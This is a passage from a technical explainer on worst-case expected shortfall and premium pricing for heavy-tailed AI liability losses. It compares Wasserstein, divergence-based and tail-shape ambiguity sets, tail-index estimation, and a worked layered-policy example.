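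Wasserstein distances of this kind also penalize overestimates and underestimates equally. *Robust distortion riskmetrics over Bregman–Wasserstein balls and their intersections* (2026) replaces the squared gap in the order-2 distance with a Bregman divergence, which is generally asymmetric, and the worst case remains tractable. An insurer could use it to penalize upward moves more or less than downward ones, but would have to choose which direction to penalize more.

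### φ-divergence balls

A φ-divergence starts from the factor L by which an alternative distribution multiplies the nominal probability of each outcome. The divergence is

D = average of φ(L) under the nominal model,

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so that leaving every probability alone costs nothing. The *Kullback–Leibler* divergence uses φ(t) = t log t, and the *chi-squared* divergence uses φ(t) = (t − 1)². The result is a pure number rather than an amount of money.

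Suppose the insurer doubles the probability of each of the ten worst years among the 1,000 simulated years and slightly lowers the probability of the others. The chi-squared divergence from the nominal model is about 0.010, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.004. The worst 1 per cent now consists of only the five largest losses, so expected shortfall rises from $20 million to $32.8 million. Reweighting cannot raise it above $80 million, the largest simulated loss, because distributions in a φ-divergence ball assign no probability to events that the nominal model rules out.

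A continuous power law has no largest loss, so if the alternative has a heavier tail than the nominal model, the likelihood ratio L increases without limit as losses grow. The faster φ grows, the more such a tail adds to the divergence.

### Kullback–Leibler balls and infinite means

The function t log t grows only slightly faster than t, so a much heavier tail adds little to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, suppose the nominal model is a power law with γ = 3 and the alternative has γ = 0.9, which gives it an infinite mean. The factor L grows like x^2.1, but the divergence is the average of log L under the alternative, which is finite. It equals log(0.9/3) + 3/0.9 − 1, or about 1.13.

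That is a large distance, but mixing the alternative with the nominal model reduces it. A mixture that gives the alternative a weight of 1 in 10,000 has a divergence of at most 0.00011 from the nominal model, and its mean is still infinite. With a small enough weight, the mixture fits inside a ball of any positive radius, so worst-case expected shortfall is infinite at every such radius for any power-law nominal model. Deo proves this under more general conditions.

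Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, had already found the same problem for power laws, lognormal distributions and the heavier-tailed Weibull distributions. They also proved that, for a broad class of divergences, a small ball contains the same kinds of tail as a large one, so reducing the radius cannot make an infinite worst case finite. For an exponential nominal model, by contrast, a sufficiently regular alternative has a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence essentially when its mean is finite, and the worst case is also finite. An insurer could therefore get a usable number by fitting a lighter tail, but that alone does not justify the choice.

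According to Birghila and colleagues, the highest probability of a loss above x in a Kullback–Leibler ball around a power law falls only in proportion to 1/log x. With γ = 3 and a radius of 0.01, the nominal model gives a loss above $1 trillion an annual probability of 10^(−18), but another distribution in the ball gives it a probability of 1 in 3,200.

Kruse and colleagues consider such a worst case overly pessimistic unless one accepts that the true mean may be infinite. For AI liability, that possibility is hard to rule out from claims data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also measures how quickly data can separate two distributions, because it equals the average gain in log-likelihood per observation when the alternative is true. For the diluted mixture, an insurer would need more than 8,000 years of losses before the expected gain reached 1, which is still weak evidence. The infinite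 worst case therefore fairly reflects what data alone can exclude, but the insurer cannot charge an infinite premium.

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* that a Kullback–Leibler ball limits only the mean of the logarithm of L, while quantities that depend on rare events require control of all its moments. They build sets that provide this control.

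### Divergences with polynomial growth

If φ(t) grows like t^p for some p above 1, heavier tails cost more. (This p is separate from the order of a Wasserstein distance. For chi-squared, it is 2.) Suppose the nominal tail index is γ and the alternative's is γ′. L then grows like x^(γ − γ′), and the average of L^p under the nominal model is finite only if p(γ − γ′) is less than γ. Rearranging,

γ′ > γ × (p − 1)/p.

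Whatever its radius, the ball contains a distribution with each index above this floor and none with an index below it. Deo reaches the same floor, as do Kruse and colleagues, but they state it for the density, whose exponent is one larger. For chi-squared divergence, the floor is γ/2.

Deo proves that, as β goes to zero, the logarithm of worst-case expected shortfall divided by the logarithm of nominal expected shortfall approaches p/(p − 1), which is 2 for chi-squared. With chi-squared, the worst case therefore grows as if the tail index had been halved. For the power law with γ = 3 and a chi-squared radius of 0.01, expected shortfall rises from $7.0 million to $11.4 million at β = 0.01, and from $32 million to $190 million at β = 0.0001.

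The result holds only if the floor is above 1, since otherwise the ball contains distributions with infinite means. Chi-squared therefore needs a nominal γ above 2. An insurer that fitted γ = 1.5 would get an infinite worst case, even though its own model has a finite expected shortfall. With a divergence of p = 4, the floor would be 1.125 and the worst case would be finite. However, raising p makes the ball allow less error in the fitted tail index.

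For light-tailed models, worst-case expected shortfall rises less under a polynomial divergence than in a Wasserstein ball. Deo finds that, in the limit, it is a constant multiple of the model's own expected shortfall. With the chi-squared divergence, that constant is 2 for an exponential tail and about 1.4 for a normal one. Simulations with a million draws showed the same contrast between light and heavy tails.

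Birghila and colleagues tried both kinds of ball on a standard insurance data set, 2,167 Danish fire claims from 1980 to 1990. They fitted the tail to the largest 5 per cent of claims and estimated an index of 2.03. A chi-squared ball would have lowered that to 1.015, only just enough for a finite mean. They instead used a polynomial divergence with p = 2.86, which keeps the index at or above 1.32. For the Wasserstein ball they used s = 1.5. They estimated each ball's radius by comparing the fitted model with the claims. Both worst cases were only slightly above the ordinary 95 per cent confidence limits for the fitted tail.

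This agreement is encouraging for fire insurance, but it partly follows from how Birghila and colleagues chose p. They set p so that the worst-case tail index matched the heavier end of the index's confidence interval. They report that s cannot be chosen from data, but trying several values changed the bounds little, and estimating the radius accurately mattered more. With thousands of claims, the choice of order may therefore be secondary over the range that the claims cover. An insurer without claims can estimate neither the radius nor the confidence interval.

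### Lognormal models

Insurers often fit a lognormal distribution, under which the logarithm of the loss is normal. Its tail is heavier than an exponential one but lighter than any power law. Kruse and colleagues describe it as the default loss model in the standard approaches of Solvency II and Basel III, and they show that neither divergence is well suited to it. A Kullback–Leibler ball around it includes distributions with infinite means. A polynomial ball includes no power laws, whatever its radius. It does include other lognormal distributions, but in the chi-squared case their variance parameter can be at most double that of the fitted model.

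An insurer that fitted a lognormal to small AI claims and drew a chi-squared ball around it would thus exclude every tail index in the tables above, even if it made the radius a thousand times larger. This seems worse than getting the infinite answer, which the insurer could at least recognize as a warning.

Kruse and colleagues propose divergences that grow faster than t log t but more slowly than any power above 1. The insurer chooses a number θ above 1. Among sufficiently regular distributions, the ball then contains those with a finite average of X^θ, including power laws with an index above θ, and the worst-case mean is finite. The worst-case distribution still has a lognormal-type tail, so here too the worst member of the ball does not have the heaviest tail. In an example on radiation from solar storms, they find that different pairs of θ and radius can give the same worst case. The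 insurer must therefore justify both numbers, and θ is an assumption about the tail that the insurer cannot derive from a distance.

### What the choice of distance decides

The table compares the balls around one nominal model, the power law with γ = 3. The Wasserstein balls have radius 0.1 ($100,000), and the divergence balls have radius 0.01. Radii of different kinds are not comparable, so the fairest comparison is between the tail indices in the second column, which do not depend on the radius.

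| Ambiguity set | Power-law tail indices it contains | Highest yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | Worst-case ES at β = 0.01 ($ million) | Worst-case ES at β = 0.0001 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model alone | 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 7.0 | 32 |
| Wasserstein, p = 2 | Above 2 | 1 in 32 million | 8.0 | 42 |
| Chi-squared | Above 1.5 | 1 in 316,000 | 11.4 | 190 |
| Wasserstein, p = 1 | Above 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 17.0 | 1,032 |
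| Kullback–Leibler | All | 1 in 1,300 | Infinite | Infinite |

The choice of set determines the heaviest tail that the calculation can include, though the people choosing usually don't say so. Birrell and colleagues openly treat the choice as a modelling decision, in which each set is a stress test against one type of change in the tail. On that view, an insurer should first decide which tail indices it considers possible and then choose a distance that allows them. For example, an insurer that believes γ could be 1.5 cannot use a Wasserstein ball of order 2 around a model with a fitted index of 3. The limit for a chi-squared ball is 1.5 itself, while a Wasserstein ball of order 1 would include 1.5 and every other index down to 1.

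The nominal model matters just as much for a φ-divergence, because the lower limit on the tail index is a fraction of the fitted index. If the insurer fits γ = 4 where the truth is 1.5, a chi-squared ball excludes indices below 2 and so misses the truth at every radius. A Wasserstein ball of order 1 avoids this problem, but it includes indices down to 1 even when the insurer has good reason to think the tail is lighter. Deo responds by building a set that excludes tails heavier than the nominal one and concentrating on estimating that tail, which requires data on some large losses.

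## Sets that constrain the tail itself

A ball around a fitted model limits how heavy the tail can be only indirectly, through the choice of distance. An insurer can instead make assumptions directly about losses too large to appear in its data. It can assume a general shape, for example that larger losses become steadily rarer, or it can estimate the tail index from the largest losses on record and exclude distributions with heavier tails. An assumption about shape is easier to defend, but the resulting bounds are much higher, and they are infinite for losses without a cap.

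### A convex tail

*Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (Lam and Mottet, 2015) assumes only that the density of losses is convex above some threshold T. The density is the curve that a very fine histogram of losses would trace. A convex tail falls more and more gently, without bumps. All the tails that actuaries commonly fit, including normal, lognormal and power-law tails, are convex far enough out. A separate cluster of very large losses above T would violate the assumption.

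The method needs three numbers, which the insurer can estimate from losses near the threshold:

- q, the probability that a loss exceeds T
- h, the density at T
- s, the steepness with which the density is falling at T.

The tail must start at height h, fall no faster than s, stay convex and have total area q. Infinitely many curves satisfy these conditions, but Lam and Mottet show that finding the worst one reduces to a much simpler problem.

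Triangles make the reduction easier to see. Draw a right-angled triangle on the loss axis with its upright side at T, its height equal to its width, and call the width Y. A weighted stack of such triangles with different widths is a convex curve, and every convex density that falls to zero is a stack of this kind. The weights act as a probability distribution for Y, and the density at a distance x above T is

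s × E[max(Y − x, 0)].

This must equal h at x = 0. A triangle of width y has an area of y²/2, and the total area must be q. So the conditions on the tail become

E[Y] = h/s and E[Y²] = 2q/s.

The insurer now has to search only over distributions of one non-negative quantity with a known mean and mean square. As in the earlier problem with a known mean and standard deviation, distributions on a few points are enough. Lam and Mottet prove that three widths suffice for any payment with an upper limit, and two if the payment only rises with the loss, or rises and then falls. Each width adds one straight segment to the density, so the worst-case tail density is piecewise linear.

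### Capped and uncapped losses

The worst-case tail takes one of two forms, depending on the payment. Suppose the insurer wants to find the highest possible probability of a loss between $4 million and $5 million. Placing probability far above $5 million does not increase this probability, so the worst-case density reaches zero at a finite loss.

An insurance layer pays its full limit on every loss above its top, so probability placed far out is not wasted. In the worst case, one width stays near the mean h/s while the other grows without limit. A triangle of width w whose weight is proportional to 1/w² has the same area for every w. It becomes an ever longer and lower wedge that always holds the same probability,

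q − h²/(2s).

Lam and Mottet describe this probability as escaping to infinity. No distribution attains the worst case, but a sequence of distributions comes arbitrarily close to it.

For a layer with limit ℓ, nearly all of the wedge eventually lies above the top of the layer and triggers a full payment. If the other triangle ends below the attachment point, the highest expected payment is therefore

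ℓ × (q − h²/(2s)).

This is finite because each loss costs the insurer at most ℓ. Without a cap, the average loss within the wedge is T + w/3, which grows without limit as w increases, while the wedge's probability stays the same. The worst-case expected loss is then infinite, and so is the worst-case expected shortfall at every β. Lam and Mottet prove that the same happens for any payment that grows like a positive power of the loss, even its square root. The only exception is q = h²/(2s), when the three inputs allow only one triangle.

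The deployer's second policy, which covers losses between $25 million and $50 million, shows how high the finite bound can be. If losses follow a power law with tail index γ, the share of the tail probability that can move to arbitrarily large losses is (γ + 2)/(2(γ + 1)), which is always more than half. With γ = 2 it is two-thirds. The deployer has a 5 per cent chance of losing more than $1 million, so with a $1 million threshold the worst case is a 3.3 per cent chance of a full $25 million payment, or an expected payment of $833,000 a year. The true expected payment is $1,000 a year. Worst-case expected shortfall at β = 0.01 is the full $25 million limit, which the insurer already knew was the most it could pay.

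A threshold closer to the layer gives a much tighter bound. At $10 million, the bound on the expected payment is $8,300 and worst-case expected shortfall is $833,000, compared with a true expected shortfall of $100,000. But this deployer loses more than $10 million only once in 2,000 years, so its own record could not supply the three inputs.

### Simulated losses and fire claims

In practice the insurer has only estimates of q, h and s. Lam and Mottet obtain them from a smoothed histogram, resample the data 1,000 times to find a confidence interval for each, and take the worst case over all values in those intervals. If the tail is convex, the result is at least as high as the true value with 95 per cent confidence.

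They compared this bound with the standard approach, which fits a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold. For heavy tails it has the form

P(excess > y) = (1 + y/(γσ))^(−γ),

where σ sets the scale and γ is the tail index. A theorem from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events, justifies the choice. For nearly all common distributions, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this formula. The theorem does not specify how high is enough. A low threshold biases the fit, and a high one leaves too few losses to fit.

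In one test, Lam and Mottet drew 200 losses from a lognormal distribution and estimated the probability of a loss within various ranges, most of which contained no data. They repeated this 100 times and counted how often each method's upper limit was at or above the true probability. Probabilities in the table are per million losses.

| Range of losses | True probability | Convex bound (average) | How often it covers the truth | Generalised Pareto upper limit (average) | How often it covers the truth |
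|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 2,140 | 10,300 | 94% | 3,870 | 62% |
| 5 to 6 | 474 | 6,120 | 99% | 1,270 | 53% |
| 7 to 8 | 34 | 3,350 | 100% | 279 | 43% |
| 9 to 10 | 3.5 | 2,310 | 100% | 103 | 37% |

The generalised Pareto limit was meant to cover the true probability at least 95 per cent of the time. In the more distant ranges it was usually too low, although its average exceeds the true probability in every row because a few samples produced very high limits. An insurer has only one sample and cannot tell whether its limit is too high or too low. The convex bound was reliable, but it rises from about 5 times the true probability in the nearest range to about 660 times in the furthest.

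The second test used the Danish fire claims from the previous section, of which 2,156 exceeded 1 million kroner. Lam and Mottet priced a layer that covers the part of a loss between 50 million and 200 million kroner. Only seven losses exceeded 50 million. When they set the threshold at 29 million, which 15 losses exceeded, the upper bound on the expected payment was 1.99 million kroner per loss. The generalised Pareto fit gave a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 million to 0.23 million for the same payment.

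The lower end of the Pareto interval is negative, which is impossible for a payment, so the interval's approximation is poor with so few large losses. The convex bound is almost nine times the interval's upper end. It equals the average payment if 1.3 per cent of losses led to the full payment of 150 million, although only 0.3 per cent reached the layer. Lam and Mottet recommend the Pareto fit for estimating the order of magnitude and the convex bound for a guarantee. The Pareto fit may also have done better here than in the simulations, because it had ten times as much data.

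### Stronger shapes

Convexity is one of a series of increasingly strong shape assumptions in *On Optimization over Tail Distributions* (Mottet and Lam, 2017). The weakest is that the density never rises, convexity comes next, and the rest restrict the density's higher derivatives. Each added assumption excludes more distributions and can lower the bound, but Mottet and Lam note that one can check only the first two by looking at a plot of the data.

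Further steps would not solve the problem of uncapped losses, because power laws of every index, including those with an infinite mean, satisfy all of these conditions. If the estimates allow for any error, the insurer can mix in a very small amount of such a tail without violating a constraint.

Mottet and Lam also allow limits on averages, which do keep the worst case finite. If the average excess over T, counted as zero for losses below T, is at most m, then the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with u = T shows that expected shortfall is at most T + m/β. The insurer then has to justify its choice of m, which for a heavy tail is as hard to estimate as the mean. Evidence that the tail is heavy does not help either. In one of Mottet and Lam's examples, which limits the mean, also requiring infinite variance leaves the worst case unchanged, because a vanishingly small weight on a heavy tail is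 enough to meet that requirement.

Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023) develop the approach further in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*. They describe how a shape constraint replaces the trade-off between bias and variance in fitting a Pareto tail with one between variance and excessive caution, since a lower threshold supplies more data but leaves more of the tail free to vary.

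The other extreme is to assume a shape that excludes heavy tails altogether. Su and colleagues study distributions with an *increasing failure rate*, a term from reliability engineering. The failure rate at x is the density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. For insurance, it measures how likely a loss that has reached x is to stop there. Under a power law the rate is γ/x, which falls as losses grow, so the assumption rules out every power law. It just allows the exponential distribution, whose rate is constant.

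With a mean of $1 million and an increasing failure rate, Su and colleagues find that worst-case expected shortfall is that of the exponential distribution,

1 + log(1/β),

in millions of dollars. At β = 0.01 this is $5.6 million, compared with $100 million when the mean is the only constraint. The improvement is large because the assumption is strong. It also implies that the standard deviation cannot exceed the mean, so it would exclude the earlier example with a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $3 million. Few insurers would accept that for liability claims.

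### Estimating the tail index

Between a convex tail, which allows every index, and an increasing failure rate, which allows no power law, the insurer can try to measure the index itself. The usual tool is the *Hill estimator*. If losses above some amount v follow a power law, the logarithm of X/v has an exponential distribution with mean 1/γ. So the insurer takes the k largest losses, divides each by the next largest loss after them, averages the logarithms and inverts the result:

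γ̂ = 1 / average of log(loss/v).

In the 1,000 simulated years used earlier, the ten largest losses are $80, 35, 22, 15, 12, 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5 million, and the eleventh is also $5 million. The logarithms of the ten losses, each divided by the eleventh, average 0.986, so the estimated tail index is the reciprocal, 1.01. A power law with this index and a 1 per cent chance of exceeding $5 million has an expected shortfall of about $350 million at β = 0.01, whereas the ten losses average $20 million.

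Such an estimate is very fragile. Its standard error is roughly γ/√k, or about 0.3 with ten losses, so an index of 1.6 would fit these data almost as well. If the largest loss had been $100 million instead of $80 million, the estimate would have been 0.99, which would make expected shortfall infinite. AI insurers may have even fewer large losses to work with.

### A set that excludes heavier tails

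For heavy-tailed losses, Deo builds an ambiguity set around an estimate of this kind and designs it to exclude heavier tails.

1. The insurer chooses an intermediate tail level β₀, well above β, at which it still has plenty of data. With 500 losses and β = 0.01, Deo uses β₀ = 0.1, so about 50 losses lie above the corresponding quantile v.
2. Below v, the nominal model is simply the recorded losses.
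3. The Hill estimator, applied to the losses above v, gives γ̂.
4. Above v, the nominal model is the power law P(X > x) = β₀ × (x/v)^(−γ̂), which extends to losses far beyond the data.
5. The insurer draws a φ-divergence ball of radius δ around this model, using φ(t) = e^(t−1) − t, and computes the worst-case expected shortfall with a standard convex solver.

The exponential in φ excludes heavier tails. Suppose the estimated index is 3 and an alternative has an index of 2.9. The factor L by which the alternative multiplies the nominal probabilities grows slowly, like x^0.1, but the exponential of x^0.1 eventually outgrows every power of x, so the divergence is infinite. It remains infinite if the alternative is mixed with the nominal model, however small the alternative's weight. Polynomial divergences allow tail indices down to a fixed fraction of the nominal index, and Birghila and colleagues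 find the same for Rényi divergence, another common measure.

Deo calls the set *rate-preserving*. For any radius and intermediate level within fixed ranges, the logarithm of worst-case expected shortfall divided by the logarithm of true expected shortfall approaches 1 as β goes to zero, compared with 2 for a chi-squared ball around a power law. This guarantee would hold even if the worst case were always three times the true value. For light tails such as the exponential, Deo proves the stronger result that the worst case divided by the true value approaches 1. The theory does not cover the lognormal distribution, which is neither a power law nor light-tailed in Deo's sense.

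### How well the rate-preserving set performs

Deo first compared three sets on losses from known distributions. The heavy-tailed distribution had γ = 3. The table gives the worst-case expected shortfall at β = 0.01 for each set, with a radius of 0.1, as a multiple of the true expected shortfall.

| Ambiguity set | Heavy-tailed losses | Light-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
| Deo's set | 1.1 | 1.2 |
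| Chi-squared ball around the same nominal model | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Chi-squared ball around a Gaussian model | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The Gaussian model had the correct mean and variance, and its ball still missed more than two-thirds of the true figure for heavy-tailed losses.

The multiple of 1.1 is less impressive than it looks, because much of the close match comes from two errors in opposite directions. Deo supplied the true tail index, so the comparison did not test the Hill estimate. Even with the correct index, the nominal model gives just 0.63 times the true expected shortfall, because it extrapolates from β₀ = 0.1, where the heavy-tailed distribution follows its power law only roughly. The ball then raises that figure by about three-quarters.

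In a harder test, Deo estimated everything from samples of 500 losses. Across 100 samples, the worst case was at or above the true expected shortfall more than 95 per cent of the time at every β tested. The largest underestimate was 25 per cent, compared with over 60 per cent for the Gaussian model. Changing the radius from 0.01 to 0.1, or varying the intermediate level over a wide range, made little difference.

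Deo then contaminated the data by replacing about 10 per cent of the heavy-tailed losses with lognormal ones. The new set covered the truth in 87 to 93 per cent of samples, compared with only 60 to 70 per cent for a Wasserstein ball of order 1 around the raw data. This is evidence that the method tolerates contaminated data. But a lognormal tail is lighter than any power-law tail, so the contamination left the true tail index unchanged. The test did not include the more dangerous case of rare losses that make the tail heavier.

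The last of these tests used the Danish fire claims again. Deo took 30 overlapping windows of 200 claims, computed the worst case at β = 0.03 from each, and compared it with the expected shortfall of the full data set. In 26 windows the result was at or above that benchmark and lower than the chi-squared figure. In the other four it was below the benchmark, though by far less than with a Gaussian model. The windows share many claims, so they are not independent trials, and Deo uses them only to check stability. The benchmark also covers only moderately rare losses, since about 65 of the claims fall in the worst 3 per cent, so the comparison is weak evidence about losses larger than any in the record.

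Deo's procedure could lead an insurer with few claims to use a light-tailed model by default, when it would be more cautious to assume a heavy tail. Before fitting a power law, Deo tests whether the data are heavy-tailed, and uses a light-tailed model unless the test shows that the tail index is below some value M. For the fire data M was 8, and all 30 windows easily qualified as heavy-tailed. With only three losses above the intermediate quantile, however, the estimated index would have to be below 0.4 for the data to qualify.

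### Errors in the index

The main weakness of Deo's set is that, by design, it excludes every tail heavier than the estimated one, so it offers almost no protection if the true tail is heavier. The radius allows for errors in how common large losses are, but not in how quickly they become rarer with size.

In the earlier example with a fitted index of 3 and a true index of 1.5, expected shortfall at β = 0.01 is $7.0 million under the nominal model and $65 million under the true distribution. Worst-case expected shortfall in Deo's set is about $12 million with a radius of 0.1, and reaching $65 million would take a radius of more than 10^300.

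Deo's guarantee assumes that the estimated index converges to the true index as data accumulate. That is reasonable with thousands of fire claims. For a new kind of liability, the index itself is uncertain, so the insurer might want a set that allows for error in the estimate.

Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, point out that overestimating the tail index is more harmful than underestimating it. An estimate that is too low makes the insurer hold more capital than it needs, while one that is too high makes it underestimate the probability of a catastrophe by a factor that grows with the size of the loss. If the true index is 1.5 and the estimate is 3, the estimated probability of a loss a hundred times the threshold is a thousand times too small. Gösgens and colleagues also show that when the loss distribution approaches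 its power law slowly, the ordinary Hill estimate can be almost certain to be too high.

Their remedy is to lower the estimate deliberately, by multiplying it by 1 − θ for some θ between 0 and 1. The chance that the result still exceeds the true index then falls roughly like

exp(−k × (−θ − log(1 − θ))),

where k is the number of large losses used. For losses that follow a power law exactly, a cut of 30 per cent keeps this chance below 6 per cent with 50 losses. With ten losses, the same formula calls for a cut of nearly 60 per cent. Gösgens and colleagues prove that, among estimators that use the same largest losses and do not depend on the unit of currency, none achieves the same protection with a smaller bias.

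An insurer could use the lowered figure as the index in Deo's nominal model, or as a direct floor on the tail. Suppose it allows every distribution for which the probability of a loss above x is at most q × (x/T)^(−g) for all x above T. Here g is the lowest index it considers possible. The worst case is then the power law that meets this limit exactly, because no other member of the set has larger losses in the tail. For β no greater than q, worst-case expected shortfall is

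g/(g − 1) × T × (q/β)^(1/g).

The limit has to apply at every x, because the tail index describes only what happens in the very long run. A distribution with an index of 3 could still have a dangerous chance of one enormous loss before its tail begins to fall. For the deployer, with T = $1 million, q = 5 per cent and β = 0.01, the results are:

| Lowest tail index allowed, g | Worst-case expected shortfall ($ million) |
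|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 8.8 |
| 1.2 | 23 |
| 1.1 | 48 |
| 1.01 | 497 |
| 1 or below | infinite |

This calculation has no radius to tune, and it is easy to see which assumption drives the answer. It also shows that a cautious insurer can lower the estimated tail index only slightly when tails are heavy. A 30 per cent cut reduces an estimate of 3 to 2.1, which keeps the worst case finite, but it reduces 1.4 to 0.98, which makes the worst case infinite. The larger cut would reduce the estimate of 1.01 from the ten simulated losses to about 0.4.

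No estimator, however cautious, can replace an assumption about losses beyond the data. The guarantee of Gösgens and colleagues holds for each power-law-type tail as the number of losses grows, but not for all such tails at once. However long the insurer's record is, some distribution follows one pattern through every loss the insurer is likely to see and has a much heavier tail beyond. They show that only an estimator that tends to zero regardless of the data could guard against all such cases, and an index of zero would make every worst case infinite.

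## What the calculation gives an insurer pricing one policy

The worst-case expected shortfall can be infinite only when losses have no cap. A layer has a limit, so its worst-case expected shortfall is finite, and the insurer can calculate a premium from it.

### From expected shortfall to a premium

Suppose the insurer wants enough money to pay the average claim in the worst share β of years. The premium already supplies the expected loss, so investors have to put up the rest, and they want an annual return r on it. Leaving out expenses and investment income,

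premium = expected loss + r × (ES − expected loss).

The second term is the capital loading. *Ambiguity and insurance* (Walker and Dietz, 2012) counts the loading toward the funds available to pay claims, which replaces r with r/(1 + r). At r = 10 per cent this lowers the loading by one-eleventh, so using r is slightly conservative.

*Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020) offers a precedent by pricing hurricane insurance as expected loss plus a 10 per cent return on capital, although it uses VaR to set the capital. Its general formula charges only for the capital that a new policy adds to what the insurer already holds. If expected shortfall sets the capital instead, that addition is never more than the policy's own expected shortfall, because expected shortfall is subadditive. Pricing a policy on its own therefore gives an upper limit on its price.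 The capital it actually adds may be much lower if the insurer's other policies are unrelated, but not if one faulty model can trigger claims on all of them.

The worst-case premium is the highest value of the formula over the ambiguity set. The insurer should maximise the whole formula rather than each term separately, because the highest expected loss and the highest expected shortfall may occur under different distributions.

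### A worked policy

Take an invented policy for a large deployer. It attaches at $10 million and has a limit of $50 million, so it covers the part of a loss between $10 million and $60 million. The limit applies to the whole year and includes legal costs. The deployer has a 2 per cent chance each year of a loss above $10 million, and above that amount losses follow a power law:

P(X > x) = 0.02 × (x/10)^(−γ), with x in millions of dollars.

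The insurer uses β = 0.01 and r = 10 per cent. For γ = 1, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Adding up the probabilities of reaching each dollar in the layer gives an expected loss of 0.2 × log(60/10), or $0.36 million.
2. A loss exceeds $20 million with a probability of 1 per cent. The policy then pays $10 million, which is its VaR.
3. The expected payment on the part of the layer above $20 million is 0.2 × log(60/20), or $0.22 million. Dividing by β gives $22 million, and adding the VaR gives an expected shortfall of $32 million.
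4. The premium is $0.36 million plus 10 per cent of $31.6 million, or $3.5 million.

The table repeats the calculation for other tails. In the last row, every loss that reaches the layer uses all of it. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Tail above $10 million | Yearly chance of a full payment | Expected loss | Expected shortfall | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 1 in 1,800 | 0.17 | 15.0 | 1.6 |
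| γ = 1 | 1 in 300 | 0.36 | 32.0 | 3.5 |
| γ = 0.8 | 1 in 210 | 0.43 | 38.0 | 4.2 |
| Every claim exhausts the layer | 1 in 50 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 5.9 |

The capital loading makes up about 90 per cent of the premium in each of the first three rows, so the price depends far more on r and expected shortfall than on the expected loss. An insurer whose investors wanted a 15 per cent return would have to charge almost 50 per cent more.

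### What the limit does

When γ is 1 or 0.8, the deployer's expected loss is infinite, but the policy's premium is finite. An insurer that cannot rule out an infinite mean can therefore still sell this policy, and the worst-case premium is $5.9 million, or 12 per cent of the limit.

However, once a full payment has a probability of β or more, expected shortfall equals the limit and the worst case adds no information. For this policy, that happens when γ is below about 0.39. If the insurer made the weaker assumption of only a convex tail above $10 million, Lam and Mottet's bound would allow a full payment in 1.3 per cent of years even with inputs taken from the γ = 2 power law, and worst-case expected shortfall would equal the $50 million limit.

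How often losses reach the layer then matters more than how large they are. The next table varies the 2 per cent chance that was fixed in the previous table. Premiums are in millions of dollars.

| Yearly chance of reaching the layer | γ = 2 | γ = 1 | γ = 0.8 | Every claim exhausts the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.09 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 1.95 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| 2% | 1.65 | 3.52 | 4.18 | 5.90 |
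| 4% | 2.63 | 5.27 | 5.77 | 6.80 |

When the chance is 1 per cent or less, expected shortfall is 100 times the expected loss, so the premium is 10.9 times the expected loss. A fivefold mistake about frequency therefore produces a fivefold mistake in the price, while moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.8 raises the price by only a fifth. The tail index still matters if the insurer is unsure whether the tail is light or heavy, since the price more than doubles between γ = 2 and γ = 1. But if the insurer already accepts that the tail may be very heavy, it gains little from finding out exactly how heavy, and would do better to study how often losses reach $10 million.

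### The ambiguity premium

Actuaries write such premiums more generally as *distortion premiums*. They sort the possible years from mildest to worst, give each a weight that rises towards the worst years and averages 1, and charge the weighted average loss. Expected shortfall puts a weight of 1/β on the worst share β of years and zero on the rest. The formula above, with r = 10 per cent and β = 0.01, gives a weight of 10.9 to the worst 1 per cent of years and 0.9 to all the others.

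These weights are realistic in size. Escobar and Pflug (2018) report the weights of a large, unnamed reinsurer. The reinsurer's weights start at 0.84 for the mildest 85 per cent of years, reach about 15 for the worst few in a thousand, and average about 9 over the worst 1 per cent.

Escobar and Pflug then ask for the highest distortion premium in a Wasserstein ball. For a ball of order 1 with radius δ,

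worst-case premium = nominal premium + δ × largest weight.

The second term is called the *ambiguity premium*. A change in losses raises the premium most if it falls entirely in the years with the largest weight, where each dollar of average movement adds 10.9 dollars. With a radius of $100,000, the ambiguity premium is $1.09 million. For a ball of order 2, the root-mean-square weight, which is 1.41 here, replaces the largest weight, and the ambiguity premium falls to $141,000.

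The order-1 result applies only to premiums with a largest weight. Some widely used distortion premiums have none, including most versions of the *proportional hazard* premium, whose weights grow without limit towards the worst year. For these premiums, Escobar and Pflug show that the worst case in a ball of order 1 is infinite at any radius.

Escobar and Pflug point out that the ambiguity premium is the same for every contract and that the insurer can calculate it separately. For policies with limits, though, this premium can be plainly wrong. A policy that can never pay more than $1 million would carry the same $1.09 million charge. So would a fire policy with decades of claims data, unless the insurer gave it a smaller radius than a new AI policy. The insurer therefore has to account for how much is unknown entirely through its choice of the radius δ.

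An insurer can account for the limit by drawing the ball around the distribution of payments instead of losses and allowing no payments above the limit. Worst-case expected shortfall is then the lower of the limit and nominal expected shortfall plus δ/β. This also makes the ball much more useful. Suppose the nominal model has γ = 2 but the true value is γ = 1. For unlimited losses, the two distributions are infinitely far apart, because the one with γ = 1 has an infinite mean. For payments on the worked policy, the distance of order 1 is the difference between the expected payments, $0.19 million. A ball of that radius gives a worst-case expected shortfall of $34.1 million, compared with a true value of $32.0 million. The worst-case premium is $3.7 million, compared with a true value of $3.5 million.

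### Using the range of prices

An insurer can use the worst-case premium to see how much a policy's price depends on an assumption about the tail, even if it doesn't charge that premium. If it considers any γ between 0.8 and 2 possible, the policy in the worked example costs between $1.6 million and $4.2 million. An underwriter who saw only the lower figure would not know how much the assumption affects the price.

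An insurer can use the range to help choose a limit. The next table keeps the attachment point at $10 million and the chance of reaching it at 2 per cent. Premiums are in millions of dollars.

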